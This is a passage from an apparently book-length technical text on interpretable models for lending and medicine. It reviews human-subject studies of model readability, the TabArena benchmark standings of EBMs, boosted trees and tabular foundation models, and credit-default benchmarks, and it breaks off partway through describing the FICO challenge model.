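Exact curves and formulas help a lender only if its staff can use them. A loan officer might want to predict how the model's output would change for a slightly different applicant, notice when the model is wrong, or make better decisions with its help. Researchers need to test these abilities separately, because people can have one without the others.

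### Predicting the output

Logistic regression is the simplest additive model, since it uses a straight line for each feature. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, tested whether skilled people can predict what it will do. They invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan, their own employer, and 46 responded. They analysed the 36 who passed some training questions and answered more than 35% of the actual test questions.

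For each of six questions, participants saw the coefficients of two models with two features each, an input, and both models' outputs. One feature then changed, and participants said whether each output would rise or fall and by about how much (0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3). They could also answer "don't know". The researchers did not tell participants that one model was a logistic regression and the other was a straight-line approximation of it.

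Participants could not reliably judge the size of the change in the logistic model. "Don't know" was the most common answer, followed by wrong answers, and only a few were right. Most answers were right with the straight-line version, and its success rate was 23 to 50 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval). Its advantage was only 3 to 16 points for the direction of the change, because the sign of a coefficient gives the direction in both models.

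The difficulty comes from the curved relationship between log-odds and probability. In two of the questions printed in the longer version of *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, the same feature rises by 3.455 and has a coefficient of 0.301 in the logistic model, so the log-odds rise by 1.04. But the probability rises from 8.8% to 21.4% in one question and from 68.6% to 86.1% in the other, so the right answers are "around 0.1" and "around 0.2". In the straight-line version, the output rises by 0.2 in both questions.

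Anyone with a calculator can answer the logistic questions by converting the starting probability to log-odds, adding 1.04 and converting back. The instructions allowed calculators but encouraged participants to use their intuition, so the study measured what experts can see quickly rather than what they can work out. That seems a fair test for a loan officer with a customer waiting. Participants always answered the questions about the straight-line version first, which could have affected the results, but order alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

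Participants didn't seem to notice how much better they did with the straight-line version. Thirteen found that version easier to reason about and one preferred the logistic model, but the most common answer was "neither".

### Linearised additive models

Dervovic and colleagues call the straight-line version a *Linearised Additive Model* (LAM). To make one, a developer takes a trained model's log-odds score $F(x)$ and replaces the usual conversion to a probability with

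$$\hat p = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \tfrac12 + \frac{F(x)}{5.2}\right)\right)$$

This needs no retraining, because it only divides every contribution by 5.2 and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Dividing by 5.2 gives the smallest squared error of any three-piece linear approximation to the usual curve.

In the lender's four-weight regression, a late payment adds 0.5 to the log-odds, so in the LAM it adds 9.6 percentage points to the risk. The applicant with log-odds of −1.35 has a risk of 24% in the LAM and 21% in the original model. One more late payment raises these figures to 34% and 30%. The LAM's figures are slightly off from the original model's, but a loan officer can work out the LAM's new figure by adding 9.6 points to the old one.

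The cut-off causes more trouble because the LAM turns every risk below 7% into 0 and every risk above 93% into 1. If an applicant's risk rises from 2% to 3.3%, the LAM's estimate stays at zero. About 1% of the home loans that Sudjianto and colleagues studied ended in default, so a LAM for such loans would probably give nearly every borrower a risk of zero, and a lender could not use it to set interest rates.

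Dervovic and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when they are linearised, using 24 credit and bankruptcy datasets. The typical loss of AUC was 0.000 for logistic regression and 0.003 for each of two more flexible additive models. But AUC is a poor measure of the accuracy lost. When a developer linearises a model with a single layer, applicants between the two cut-offs stay in the same order, so AUC can fall only because applicants beyond a cut-off are now tied. On Australian credit data, 78% of one additive model's predictions became exactly 0 or 1, and its AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.878. On FICO's contest data, where this happened to 5% of predictions, the AUC stayed at 0.796.

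Calibration also got worse. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies grew by about 0.005, and the largest gap by about 0.03. These figures may not apply to real lending decisions, because 13 of the 24 datasets are slices of a single set of records from the company Lending Club, and the features include the amounts repaid and the amounts recovered after default, which no lender knows when deciding on a loan. With such features, the flexible additive models made predictions so extreme that linearising turned more than 80% of them into 0 or 1.

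A lender also has to decide whether to use the LAM to make decisions or only to explain the logistic model's decisions to staff. The LAM's coefficients are the real calculation only if the lender makes decisions with it. Otherwise, the LAM is a post-hoc approximation, and Rudin's objection applies. A safer option may be to keep the logistic model and have the software recalculate the probability whenever a loan officer changes a feature.

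### Noticing mistakes

People also have trouble with models that don't use log-odds, so log-odds can't be the only obstacle. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 1,250, 750, 1,000 and 800 people recruited online. The experiments used a linear model of New York apartment prices that adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. In the first three, the model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment.

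People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing what the model would predict, while those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, even compared with people who saw none.

The test of whether people notice a model's mistakes used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it too high because it adds the full amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. The invented apartment had no true price, but seeing the coefficients also led to worse estimates of the sale price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

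In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it returned among participants who received no warning, but the coefficients made no significant difference among those who received a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. They also suspected that people who had just worked out the model's high price were reluctant to move away from it. This reluctance can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask participants to guess the model's prediction.

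The participants in the apartment experiments judged one case after another, whereas the researchers who found the misleading effect of asthma in the pneumonia model's plots were examining the model itself and had time to ask whether each curve made medical sense. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had also chosen their unusual apartments by reading the model's coefficients and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms. A readable model can therefore help reviewers find faults before deployment without helping the people who use it every day, so a hospital shouldn't rely on busy doctors to catch what its reviewers missed.

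### Making better decisions

For ordinary apartments, people who had any version of the model estimated prices better than people who had none. Seeing the coefficients did not improve their estimates further. People followed the two-feature model with visible coefficients no more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden ones, although on average they would have done better by accepting either model's predictions unchanged. In the first two experiments, the group that saw eight coefficients made the worst estimates of the four groups that had a model.

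The participants were not property experts, whereas loan officers or doctors may know things about a case that the model doesn't. Explanations did help the radiologists who looked for lung lesions. But *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025) cites two meta-analyses which concluded that improvements in people's performance could not be credited to the explanations.

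To test the plots of EBMs, Rosenberger and colleagues taught 108 people with at least two years of management experience to read them. Each participant then acted as a manager of a bike-rental company and wrote five insights based on a model of hourly demand. The 92 available models had similar accuracy but differed in their features, pairs, bins and monotonicity constraints. Half the participants received a model chosen to match their earlier ratings, and the others received one at random.

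Matching made no significant difference. The insights averaged 1.82 out of 6 with matched models and 1.88 with random ones, and most of them just described the plots. One participant wrote only that rentals were "busiest on Friday and Saturday". Yet both groups rated the plots' usefulness at almost 6 out of 7. Insights earned points for being specific, complex and connected to the business, but not for being correct. Also, no group had an opaque model, so the experiment can't show whether the plots helped anyone.

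The 53 people in the matched group ended up with 44 different models, which Rosenberger and colleagues take as a sign of individual needs. This count is weak evidence, because 53 random draws from 92 models would give about 40 different ones. The participants' consistent ratings are better evidence that they had different tastes. Even so, a lender has little reason to give each employee a different model if the preferred one doesn't help.

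The bike-rental model had only five features and at most three pairwise interactions. An EBM for loans could have many more interactions, and these are likely to be the hardest part to read. In a test of *FINCH* (2025), a tool for explaining opaque models, even participants with extensive machine-learning experience had the most trouble with the display of interactions.

### Reading a ReLU network

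Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work through small models by hand. Participants calculated a yes-or-no prediction, then said what the prediction would be after a small change to one feature. They could look at their earlier work but had no space to repeat the calculation. The models had two to five features with no real-world meaning, and the ReLU network had three units in each hidden layer. These are the results for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said that they had really tried:

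| Model | Calculated the prediction correctly | Predicted the effect of the change correctly | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| ReLU network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Random guessing would score 50% in each of the first two columns and 25% in the last. For the ReLU network, people predicted the effect of a change no better than chance, after correction for multiple tests. Some took more than half an hour to calculate the network's output.

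But the participants worked through the network unit by unit and never saw its local linear models, which can be much simpler. In one example, the inputs are $a = -85$ and $b = -17$, and the calculation takes 18 multiplications. All three units in the last hidden layer are off, so the local linear model is the constant −4.78. Participants then had to say what would happen if $a$ fell to −89. The activation pattern stays the same, so the score does too. Someone with the local linear model and a description of its region could have answered immediately.

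Some findings about linear models probably carry over to local linear models. If the score is in log-odds, each formula is a logistic regression within its region, so people should have the same trouble judging changes in probability as they do with any logistic regression. Long formulas should also be harder to use than short ones. If eight coefficients made people worse at guessing a price, the 35 in each formula of the FICO network are unlikely to help.

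With a ReLU network, unlike the linear models in these experiments, the reader must also know whether a change would move the applicant into another region, where the coefficients may be different. A display could warn the reader when this happens. A flag for new activation patterns may help less than the message about unusual apartments did, because a loan officer can't tell from an activation pattern what is odd about the applicant, whereas the apartment message included the odd combination.

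### Testing a model on staff

A lender or hospital can adapt these experiments before deploying a model. The participants should be the people who will use the model, working on realistic cases under normal time pressure. They are randomly assigned to see the prediction alone or the prediction with the model's curves or formulas. A third group working without the model would show whether the prediction itself helps.

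| Ability | Task | Result that counts against the model or its display |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Change one feature and ask for the new probability, for applicants at low, middle and high risk | Staff who see the curves are no closer to the right answer than staff who see only the original prediction |
| Noticing mistakes | Mix sound predictions with some that the testers know to be wrong, and ask which ones to override | Staff who see the curves catch fewer errors, or override more sound predictions without catching more errors |
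| Making better decisions | Ask for decisions on past cases whose outcomes are known | Decisions are no better with the curves than with the prediction alone, or are worse than with no model |

Some of the wrong predictions should come from unusual cases, like the apartment with three bathrooms, and others from faults in a curve, like the asthma effect. The lender knows the outcome of a past application only if it approved the loan, so the decision task can't show how staff would handle the kinds of applicants the lender used to refuse.

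The number of participants depends on the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose staff catch 50% of errors without the curves, and the lender wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. If every answer were independent, it would need $n = 93$ answers per group. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so with $m$ cases per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between that person's answers, each group needs about

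$$N = n\,\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}$$

people. With 12 cases each and a correlation of 0.2, that is 25 people per group. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% would take about 95. A hospital department with 20 doctors can instead have each doctor use both displays, on different cases and in random order. This usually needs fewer people, but it will still miss small effects.

The organisation should write down which results would change its plans before it runs the test. It should consider the whole confidence interval, because a small test can easily show no significant difference even when the curves help or do harm. Staff ratings shouldn't decide the matter, since people gave high ratings to plots that taught them little and saw no advantage in a format that made them far more accurate. If the curves don't improve decisions, the organisation can hide them during daily work and keep them for reviewers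 and refusal notices. If staff make worse decisions with the model than without it, the organisation shouldn't deploy it just because its curves are readable.

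## Accuracy on general benchmarks

A lender can lose money by using a readable model if an opaque one would have predicted defaults better. Developers of readable models usually compare their accuracy with that of other models on a handful of datasets. Benchmarks compare many methods on dozens or hundreds of datasets under common rules, so they give a better idea of how much less accurate readable models typically are.

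### What a fair comparison needs

TabArena is a public leaderboard for tabular models, and its rules are a useful standard for judging other comparisons. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. The excluded datasets included duplicates, tables made from images, and tasks for which a random split into training and test cases would be unrealistic. They ran most methods with default settings and with 200 random alternatives, and used cross-validation to choose among them. The developers of EBMs provided the range of settings for that model.

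Unequal tuning can reverse the result of a comparison. IGANN is an additive model that starts with straight lines and uses neural networks to bend them where they fit poorly. In a study by its developers, it could beat the EBM, especially on small datasets. Billa and colleagues found the EBM ahead more often and attribute the difference to the earlier study's settings, which did not let the EBM use pairs of features.

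A single split into training and test data is rarely enough to compare models. On TabArena's blood-donation data, a typical model's AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.03 across splits. The EBM averages 0.743 and logistic regression 0.755, so either could easily come out ahead on a single split. TabArena therefore uses 30 splits for datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows and nine for larger ones.

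The baseline in a comparison has to be as strong as its developers can make it. Averaging several tuned versions of a model usually improves it. Without this step, the top three models on TabArena in 2025 would all have fallen behind the fourth, the boosted-tree package CatBoost. A weak baseline can bias a comparison for or against readable models. In *REALM*'s table, the weak baseline was a readable model, an additive model with larger errors than a linear regression.

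### Comparing readable models with each other

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) argue against a trade-off in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, a comparison centred on modern additive models. Billa and colleagues consider its evidence strong. They chose the EBM and IGANN for their own study partly because Kruschel and colleagues found that these two offered the best combinations of accuracy and interpretability among recent additive models. Billa and colleagues also criticise the earlier study for its narrow selection of datasets and for an interpretability score that ranked decision trees low. The finding on accuracy doesn't depend on that score, but it does depend on which opaque models were compared, and the strongest ones now available came out in 2026, after the study.

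Billa and colleagues used far more datasets, 137 for regression and 79 for classification with yes-or-no outcomes. They tested nine methods for regression and seven for classification, a total of sixteen that counts four methods twice because they appear in both groups. They gave each method up to 50 tuning trials per setting and limited decision trees to six levels to keep them readable.

In regression, the EBM ranked first, followed by IGANN, L1-penalized polynomial regression, and *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data. The difference in scores between symbolic regression and the EBM was not statistically significant. Symbolic regression did well on small datasets but worse on larger ones, apparently because the selection rule favored very short formulas.

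For yes-or-no outcomes, which matter most in lending and medicine, the methods had no such order. The EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did poorly, but the other methods' results overlapped. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict how well the methods would do on a dataset from its measurable properties, such as its size and how far its classes overlap. These properties explained 64% of the variation in average performance for regression but only 28% for classification. A lender therefore has to test several readable classifiers rather than choose one from a description of its data.

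They repeated the ranking under distribution shift, where the test data differ systematically from the training data. For regression, they held out one quarter of the outcome's range, such as the most expensive houses, and tested on it. The EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, while decision trees and polynomial regression fell in the ranking. For classification, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two, and the rankings again overlapped.

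Neither test closely resembles what happens to a lender in a recession. Holding out a quarter of the range is harsher than ordinary drift, because the model has to predict values it has never seen. Changing only the share of defaulters is milder, because the distribution of features within each class stays the same. That change would not affect a model's expected AUC. It does affect the F1 score that Billa and colleagues used, which combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

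The study included no boosted ensembles, deep networks or foundation models. It can therefore help a lender choose among interpretable models, but it does not measure how much accuracy any of them loses compared with those more complex models.

### How a small difference becomes a large rating

TabArena does include opaque rivals. It scores yes-or-no predictions by AUC, predictions with more than two classes by log-loss (which punishes confident wrong probabilities), and numerical predictions by RMSE. The leaderboard then converts these scores into *Elo ratings*, a system that comes from chess. If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that A beats B on a dataset is

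$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

An untuned random forest has a rating of 1,000 by definition. A 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. The margin of each win doesn't affect the rating, so a model whose AUC is 0.001 higher on ten of eleven datasets has the same lead as one whose AUC is 0.1 higher on those ten.

In the results Erickson and colleagues published for each dataset, LightGBM, another boosted-tree package, has a higher AUC than the EBM on 15 of the first 21 yes-or-no tasks in alphabetical order, a lower one on four, and the same one to three decimals on two. Counting a tie as half a win, LightGBM wins 76% of the time, which would correspond to a lead of about 200 Elo points. But the median difference in AUC is only 0.002, which means that among 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative case, LightGBM typically puts two more in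 the right order.

TabArena also reports *improvability*, which does take the size of a difference into account:

$$\text{improvability} = \frac{\text{error} - \text{lowest error of any method}}{\text{error}} \times 100\%$$

For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 − AUC. Improvability therefore exaggerates differences on tasks that are nearly solved. When detecting contaminants in hazelnut spread, the EBM had an AUC of 0.976 and the best model 0.992, so the EBM's improvability was (0.024 − 0.008)/0.024, or 67%. On a dataset about the biological effects of molecules, the AUCs were 0.866 and 0.876, and the improvability was 7%. In Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on the company's own foundation model, two datasets with AUCs above 0.997, including the hazelnut data, account for most of the model's remaining disadvantage against a rival on this measure.

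The same lead can also look larger in Elo than in improvability. TabPFN-3.5 is 424 Elo points ahead of LightGBM on TabArena's 36 smaller datasets and 721 points ahead on the 15 larger ones, but the difference in improvability is nearly the same, at 9.1 and 10.3 percentage points. Larger test sets contain less noise, so the better model probably wins more consistently on them, which widens the Elo gap.

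### The TabArena standings in late 2026

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes the full 99-entry leaderboard as of October 2026. In this table, "tuned" means tuned and averaged over several settings.

| Model | Elo, all 51 datasets | Elo, 38 classification datasets | Elo, 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 |
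| LightGBM, tuned | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| Standard neural network, tuned | 1,271 | 1,298 | 1,249 |
| EBM, tuned | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| EBM, default | 1,192 | 1,245 | 1,043 |
| LightGBM, default | 1,184 | 1,185 | 1,233 |
| Linear or logistic regression, tuned | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

Tabular foundation models hold the top 19 places overall. The best EBM entry ranks 58th overall, 53rd in classification and 70th in regression. Fewer distinct methods beat it than these ranks suggest, because many methods appear two or three times with different settings. Going by its rating, the EBM would lose to tuned LightGBM on 66% of classification datasets and 89% of regression datasets. The regression figure is uncertain because it is based on 13 datasets and the EBM's 95% interval extends 190 points below its rating.

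With default settings, the EBM is slightly ahead of LightGBM overall and 60 points ahead in classification. Tuning and averaging add 227 points to LightGBM's overall rating but only 63 to the EBM's. A comparison that left the boosted trees at their defaults could therefore suggest that readability doesn't reduce accuracy.

Averaging the probabilities of several EBMs also makes the model harder to interpret, because the result is no longer exactly additive in log-odds and has no single set of curves. A lender can avoid this by averaging the curves instead, as an EBM already does with its outer bags. Without the extra averaging over settings, the tuned EBM's overall rating is only slightly lower, at 1,220.

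The gap between the EBM and boosted trees is now much smaller than the gap between boosted trees and the leading foundation models. In classification, improvability is 22.1% for the tuned EBM, 19.3% for tuned LightGBM and 5.7% for Kumo-Tabular. Across all datasets, the EBM's improvability rose from 14.4% on the 2025 leaderboard to 20.6% in October 2026, probably because new models lowered the best error on many datasets, not because the EBM got worse.

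TabArena splits data randomly, which favors foundation models more than some real tasks do. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 datasets, also tests models on later periods or on groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. Foundation models lead there too, but the best one beats tuned LightGBM by 9.6 percentage points of improvability, compared with 12.7 on TabArena. Prior Labs reports that tuned and averaged neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on the grouped, temporal and large datasets. Cheng and colleagues' tables for BeyondArena include linear models but no EBM, so they don't show how well additive models handle such changes.

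### Differences on individual datasets

A lender can't work out from ratings how many more defaults a model would catch, so the raw scores are more useful. The scores below come from the 2025 comparison by Erickson and colleagues. The first three columns show results for tuned and averaged models, and the last shows the best result of any single type of model.

| Task and measure | Linear or logistic | EBM | LightGBM | Best |
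|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late deliveries (AUC) | 0.722 | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.744 |
| Customers who leave (AUC) | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.932 |
| Bank marketing (AUC) | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.766 | 0.766 |
| Airline satisfaction (AUC) | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Employee access requests (AUC) | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.858 | 0.883 |
| Concrete strength (RMSE) | 8.150 | 4.371 | 4.212 | 4.118 |
| Diamond prices (RMSE) | 1,144 | 612 | 519 | 510 |
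| Airfoil noise (RMSE) | 4.743 | 1.935 | 1.451 | 1.074 |

On the same 21 yes-or-no tasks, the EBM's AUC is a median of 0.015 higher than logistic regression's and 0.008 lower than the best model's. The second figure somewhat overstates the EBM's disadvantage, because the best model for each dataset was chosen after seeing the test results. That figure also predates the foundation models of 2026, for which Cheng and colleagues give only aggregate scores.

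A lender's own data may not resemble the median dataset. On the customer data, an EBM recovers nearly all the accuracy that logistic regression loses. On the access requests, it does worse than logistic regression, and CatBoost, which is designed for features with many categories, does best. The EBM's error is 18% higher than LightGBM's on diamond prices and 33% higher on airfoil noise.

### Why the difference is often small

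One reason is noise in the outcomes. Two applicants with identical records can have different luck, and no model can tell them apart. Suppose that chance flips each yes-or-no outcome with probability $q$, whatever the features. A model that would be right in a share $a$ of cases without the flips then has a measured accuracy of

$$q + (1-2q)\,a$$

Any difference in accuracy between two models is multiplied by $1-2q$, so a five-point advantage shrinks to three points when $q$ is 0.2. A flexible model may also learn some of the flipped labels in its training data, which can reduce the remaining advantage.

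Noise therefore brings more models within a given margin of the best one, and so enlarges the Rashomon set. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) connect the size of this set to the existence of simple, accurate models. In its basic form, the argument takes a family $F$ of flexible models with loss $L$ and best member $f^*$, and defines the set as

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

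Suppose that every model in $F$ is within a distance $\delta$ of some simple model in $F$, and that $R(\varepsilon)$ contains a ball of radius $\delta$. Then there is a simple model within $\delta$ of the ball's centre. This model lies in the ball, and therefore in $R(\varepsilon)$, so its loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

The conclusion follows from the two assumptions, but a lender can't easily check either. It would need to know how closely its readable models approximate the flexible ones, and the set of good models is usually too large to list. The lender learns more by fitting an EBM and comparing its held-out error with a strong opaque model's.

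The TabArena results fit the account of noise only loosely. The EBM's median disadvantage against LightGBM is under 0.001 on the eight yes-or-no tasks where the outcome is hard to predict (the EBM's AUC is below 0.8), and 0.002 on the other 13. The airline data are a clearer case. Satisfaction there is almost fully predictable, so there is little noise to obscure the difference between the models. The EBM puts 14 in 1,000 pairs of customers in the wrong order, compared with five for LightGBM.

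### When the difference is large

An EBM with pairs can't represent effects that depend on three or more features together. In an extreme case, there are three independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time, and the outcome is positive when an odd number of them are present. Knowing one or two of the features leaves the chance of a positive outcome at 50%, so every curve and pair function is flat, and the EBM gives everyone the same prediction. A decision tree with three levels can represent the outcome perfectly. Real effects are rarely this hard to detect from single features and pairs, but physical outcomes such as airfoil noise may well depend on combinations of features that pairs can't express. The EBM's error on the airfoil data could also come from using too few pairs, or curves too coarse for a smooth relationship.

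Foundation models have another advantage because they have already learned typical relationships between features and outcomes from artificial tables. An EBM must learn every curve from the lender's own records. Pretraining should therefore help most when there are few records, and in 2025 Erickson and colleagues found that foundation models were strongest on small datasets. By September 2026, the models' lead extended to tables with 10,000 to 100,000 training rows, so a shortage of data can't fully explain it.

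Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining more directly by keeping an existing foundation model's architecture and changing only the artificial tables used to train it. The model's Elo rating rose by 228 points in regression but by only 12 in classification. Better artificial tables thus helped most with numerical outcomes, where EBMs are also furthest behind. TabDistill uses TabPFN to select an EBM's feature pairs, which gives the EBM a little of what TabPFN learned in pretraining, but the EBM still learns its curves from the lender's data.

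### Small ReLU networks

TabArena provides little direct evidence about ReLU networks small enough to unwrap. It tunes its networks for accuracy, and by default it averages eight networks trained on different parts of the data. Even if each network had only ten ReLU units, averaging their log-odds would produce an 80-unit network with many more regions than any one of them.

The benchmark's standard neural network is still a rough guide to how accurate a small ReLU network would be. After tuning, its rating is within a few points of the EBM's in classification and about 100 points higher in regression. With default settings, its overall rating is 1,072, well below that of an untuned EBM, so a modeller who trains one network without much tuning shouldn't expect to match an EBM's accuracy. A network with ten hidden units can represent fewer patterns than the benchmark's networks, so it would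 probably do worse on a large table with strong interactions. On a small, noisy table, this limit could help by keeping it from fitting the noise.

Published tests of very small networks cover only a few datasets, and most come from the developers of methods for simplifying such networks. Flattening, for example, reduced accuracy only slightly on loan data but more on curved artificial patterns. A proper benchmark would train networks with perhaps 5 to 20 hidden units on TabArena's splits, without averaging, and report the number of occupied regions next to each score. It would also need a well-tuned logistic regression and an EBM on the same splits to show whether a small network had learned anything that a simpler model missed.

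## Accuracy in credit, medicine and criminal justice

TabArena's datasets cover many subjects, including bank customers, blood donors, diamonds and airfoils, so its average results may not hold for a lender or a hospital. Studies within one field are more relevant, but many leave out a model that a lender or hospital would want to compare.

### Predicting default

Credit researchers have long expected tree ensembles to beat logistic regression by a moderate margin. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) traces this expectation to a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers, in which ensembles gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with current models, testing 33 classifiers on 14 datasets with 1,000 to 532,428 borrowers and default rates of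 6.7% to 40%. Ordinary models got 20 tuning trials on each data split, while the foundation models ran with their default settings.

| Model | Mean AUC | Mean KS | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 0.764 | 0.428 | 0.125 |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 0.760 | 0.418 | 0.127 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.398 | 0.133 |
| LightGBM | 0.747 | 0.395 | 0.132 |
| Random forest | 0.739 | 0.375 | 0.136 |
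| XGBoost | 0.725 | 0.361 | 0.135 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.333 | 0.144 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is easier to relate to lending than AUC. It is the share of defaulters a lender would refuse minus the share of borrowers who repay that it would refuse, at the cut-off where this difference is largest. It averages 43 percentage points with TabPFN-3 and 33 with logistic regression. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

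TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets and CatBoost on 13, but its lead over CatBoost was often negligible. Baesens and colleagues counted any difference below 0.01 as a tie and estimated a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 is better than CatBoost and a 43% probability that the two tie.

The accuracy lost by using a readable model also depends on which opaque model it is compared with. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes XGBoost as one of the best opaque models for credit scoring, but here it scored only 0.011 higher than logistic regression and did worse than a random forest. A lender that had tested only XGBoost would have concluded that using logistic regression sacrifices almost no accuracy.

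During TabPFN-3's pretraining on artificial tables, its developers repeatedly hid some of the outcomes and had the network predict them from the rest. To score an applicant $x_*$, the lender feeds in its whole table $D$ of past borrowers along with the applicant, and the network outputs an approximation of

$$p(y_* \mid x_*, D)$$

in a single pass. Because the training tables were artificial, the network cannot have memorised any of the 14 datasets. But the calculation runs through both the network's weights and the lender's records, so fitting the model to a new portfolio produces no formula that anyone could print.

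### The missing additive model

None of the 33 classifiers is an additive model, although Baesens and colleagues mention additive models among the readable methods that often lose little accuracy. Their logistic regression is also simpler than the scorecards lenders use. A traditional scorecard divides each feature into bins and replaces each bin with its *weight of evidence*, a number based on how good and bad borrowers are distributed across the bins, so a feature's effect on the log-odds can be nonlinear. In the benchmark, logistic regression received ordinary numerical columns, so every effect on the log-odds was linear.

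Baesens and colleagues also compressed the three widest datasets, which had 120 to 2,986 features, into at most 99 *principal components*, or weighted mixtures of the original features. A logistic regression on such mixtures is hard to interpret because its coefficients no longer correspond to individual facts about the borrower. The 0.050 gap between logistic regression and TabPFN-3 is therefore a poor estimate of the accuracy a lender would lose by using an EBM or a good scorecard, and it is probably too high. FICO's contest data give some idea of how much accuracy binning alone can recover.

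### Few records and rare defaults

Baesens and colleagues shrank nine large datasets to test how much pretraining helps a lender with few records. With 750 borrowers, the AUC was 0.700 for the pretrained model TabPFN-3, 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression. With 30,000, TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost fell to 0.009. Size was not the only influence, however, since TabPFN-3's largest relative gain over CatBoost on the full datasets came on a proprietary portfolio of 100,000 loans.

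In another experiment, defaulters were removed from six large datasets to imitate portfolios in which very few borrowers default. When 15% of borrowers defaulted, the AUC was 0.783 for TabPFN-3, 0.770 for CatBoost and 0.716 for logistic regression. When 0.25% defaulted, the AUCs were 0.718, 0.683 and 0.689, respectively. Logistic regression was then more accurate than CatBoost, and its gap to TabPFN-3 had shrunk from 0.067 to 0.029.

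The evidence that logistic regression overtakes CatBoost is weak, because so few defaulters remain at that default rate. The smallest of the six datasets has about 23,400 borrowers who repaid, so it can include only about 59 defaulters, or 12 in each test set. The crossing disappeared when the researchers smoothed their curves. They also ran every model with default settings in this experiment, which tends to hurt boosted trees more than logistic regression. It is safer to conclude that CatBoost lost its large lead. This is plausible because each new split in a tree relies on fewer defaulters, while logistic regression estimates only one weight per column.

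### Getting the average right

A lender that sets aside money for losses needs the predicted default rate to be right on average. Logistic regression did best on this measure, with a predicted rate that was too low by an average of 0.08 percentage points over the 14 datasets. TabPFN-3's predictions were too low on every dataset, by an average of 1.42 points, and CatBoost's were too high by an average of 1.27 points. In a portfolio of 10,000 loans, an underestimate of 1.42 points means 142 more defaults than the lender planned for.

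Part of this advantage is built into the method. Fitting a logistic regression with a free intercept forces

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat p_i) = 0$$

on the training data, so the average prediction equals the observed default rate there. Randomly chosen test borrowers have nearly the same default rate, and the average comes out right for them too. Additive models fitted by penalised splines share this property. It offers no protection in a recession, when the default rate itself changes.

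The 0.08 figure is also an average of signed errors, so an overestimate on one dataset can cancel an underestimate on another. A correct average doesn't guarantee accurate individual predictions. For example, a model that gave every borrower the portfolio's default rate would be perfectly calibrated on average but useless for deciding whom to refuse. TabPFN-3 has the better Brier score, so its individual probabilities were closer to the outcomes despite the bias. A lender can remove most of the bias by adding a constant to every log-odds score, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

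Lenders also predict how much of a defaulted loan they will lose. On seven datasets for this task, TabPFN-3 explained 54% of the variation in losses, CatBoost 49% and linear regression 34%. As on TabArena, the simplest readable model falls much further behind when predicting a number than when predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

### The FICO challenge

FICO's 2018 contest is the strongest case for readable models in credit. The contest's home-equity data have 23 features from credit-bureau records before preprocessing. The label is whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. A team from Duke and other universities won FICO's recognition award with a model built from ten sub-scores, which Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. They built it as follows:

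1. For each feature, find the cut-offs that best separate defaulters from the rest, in the way a decision tree would.
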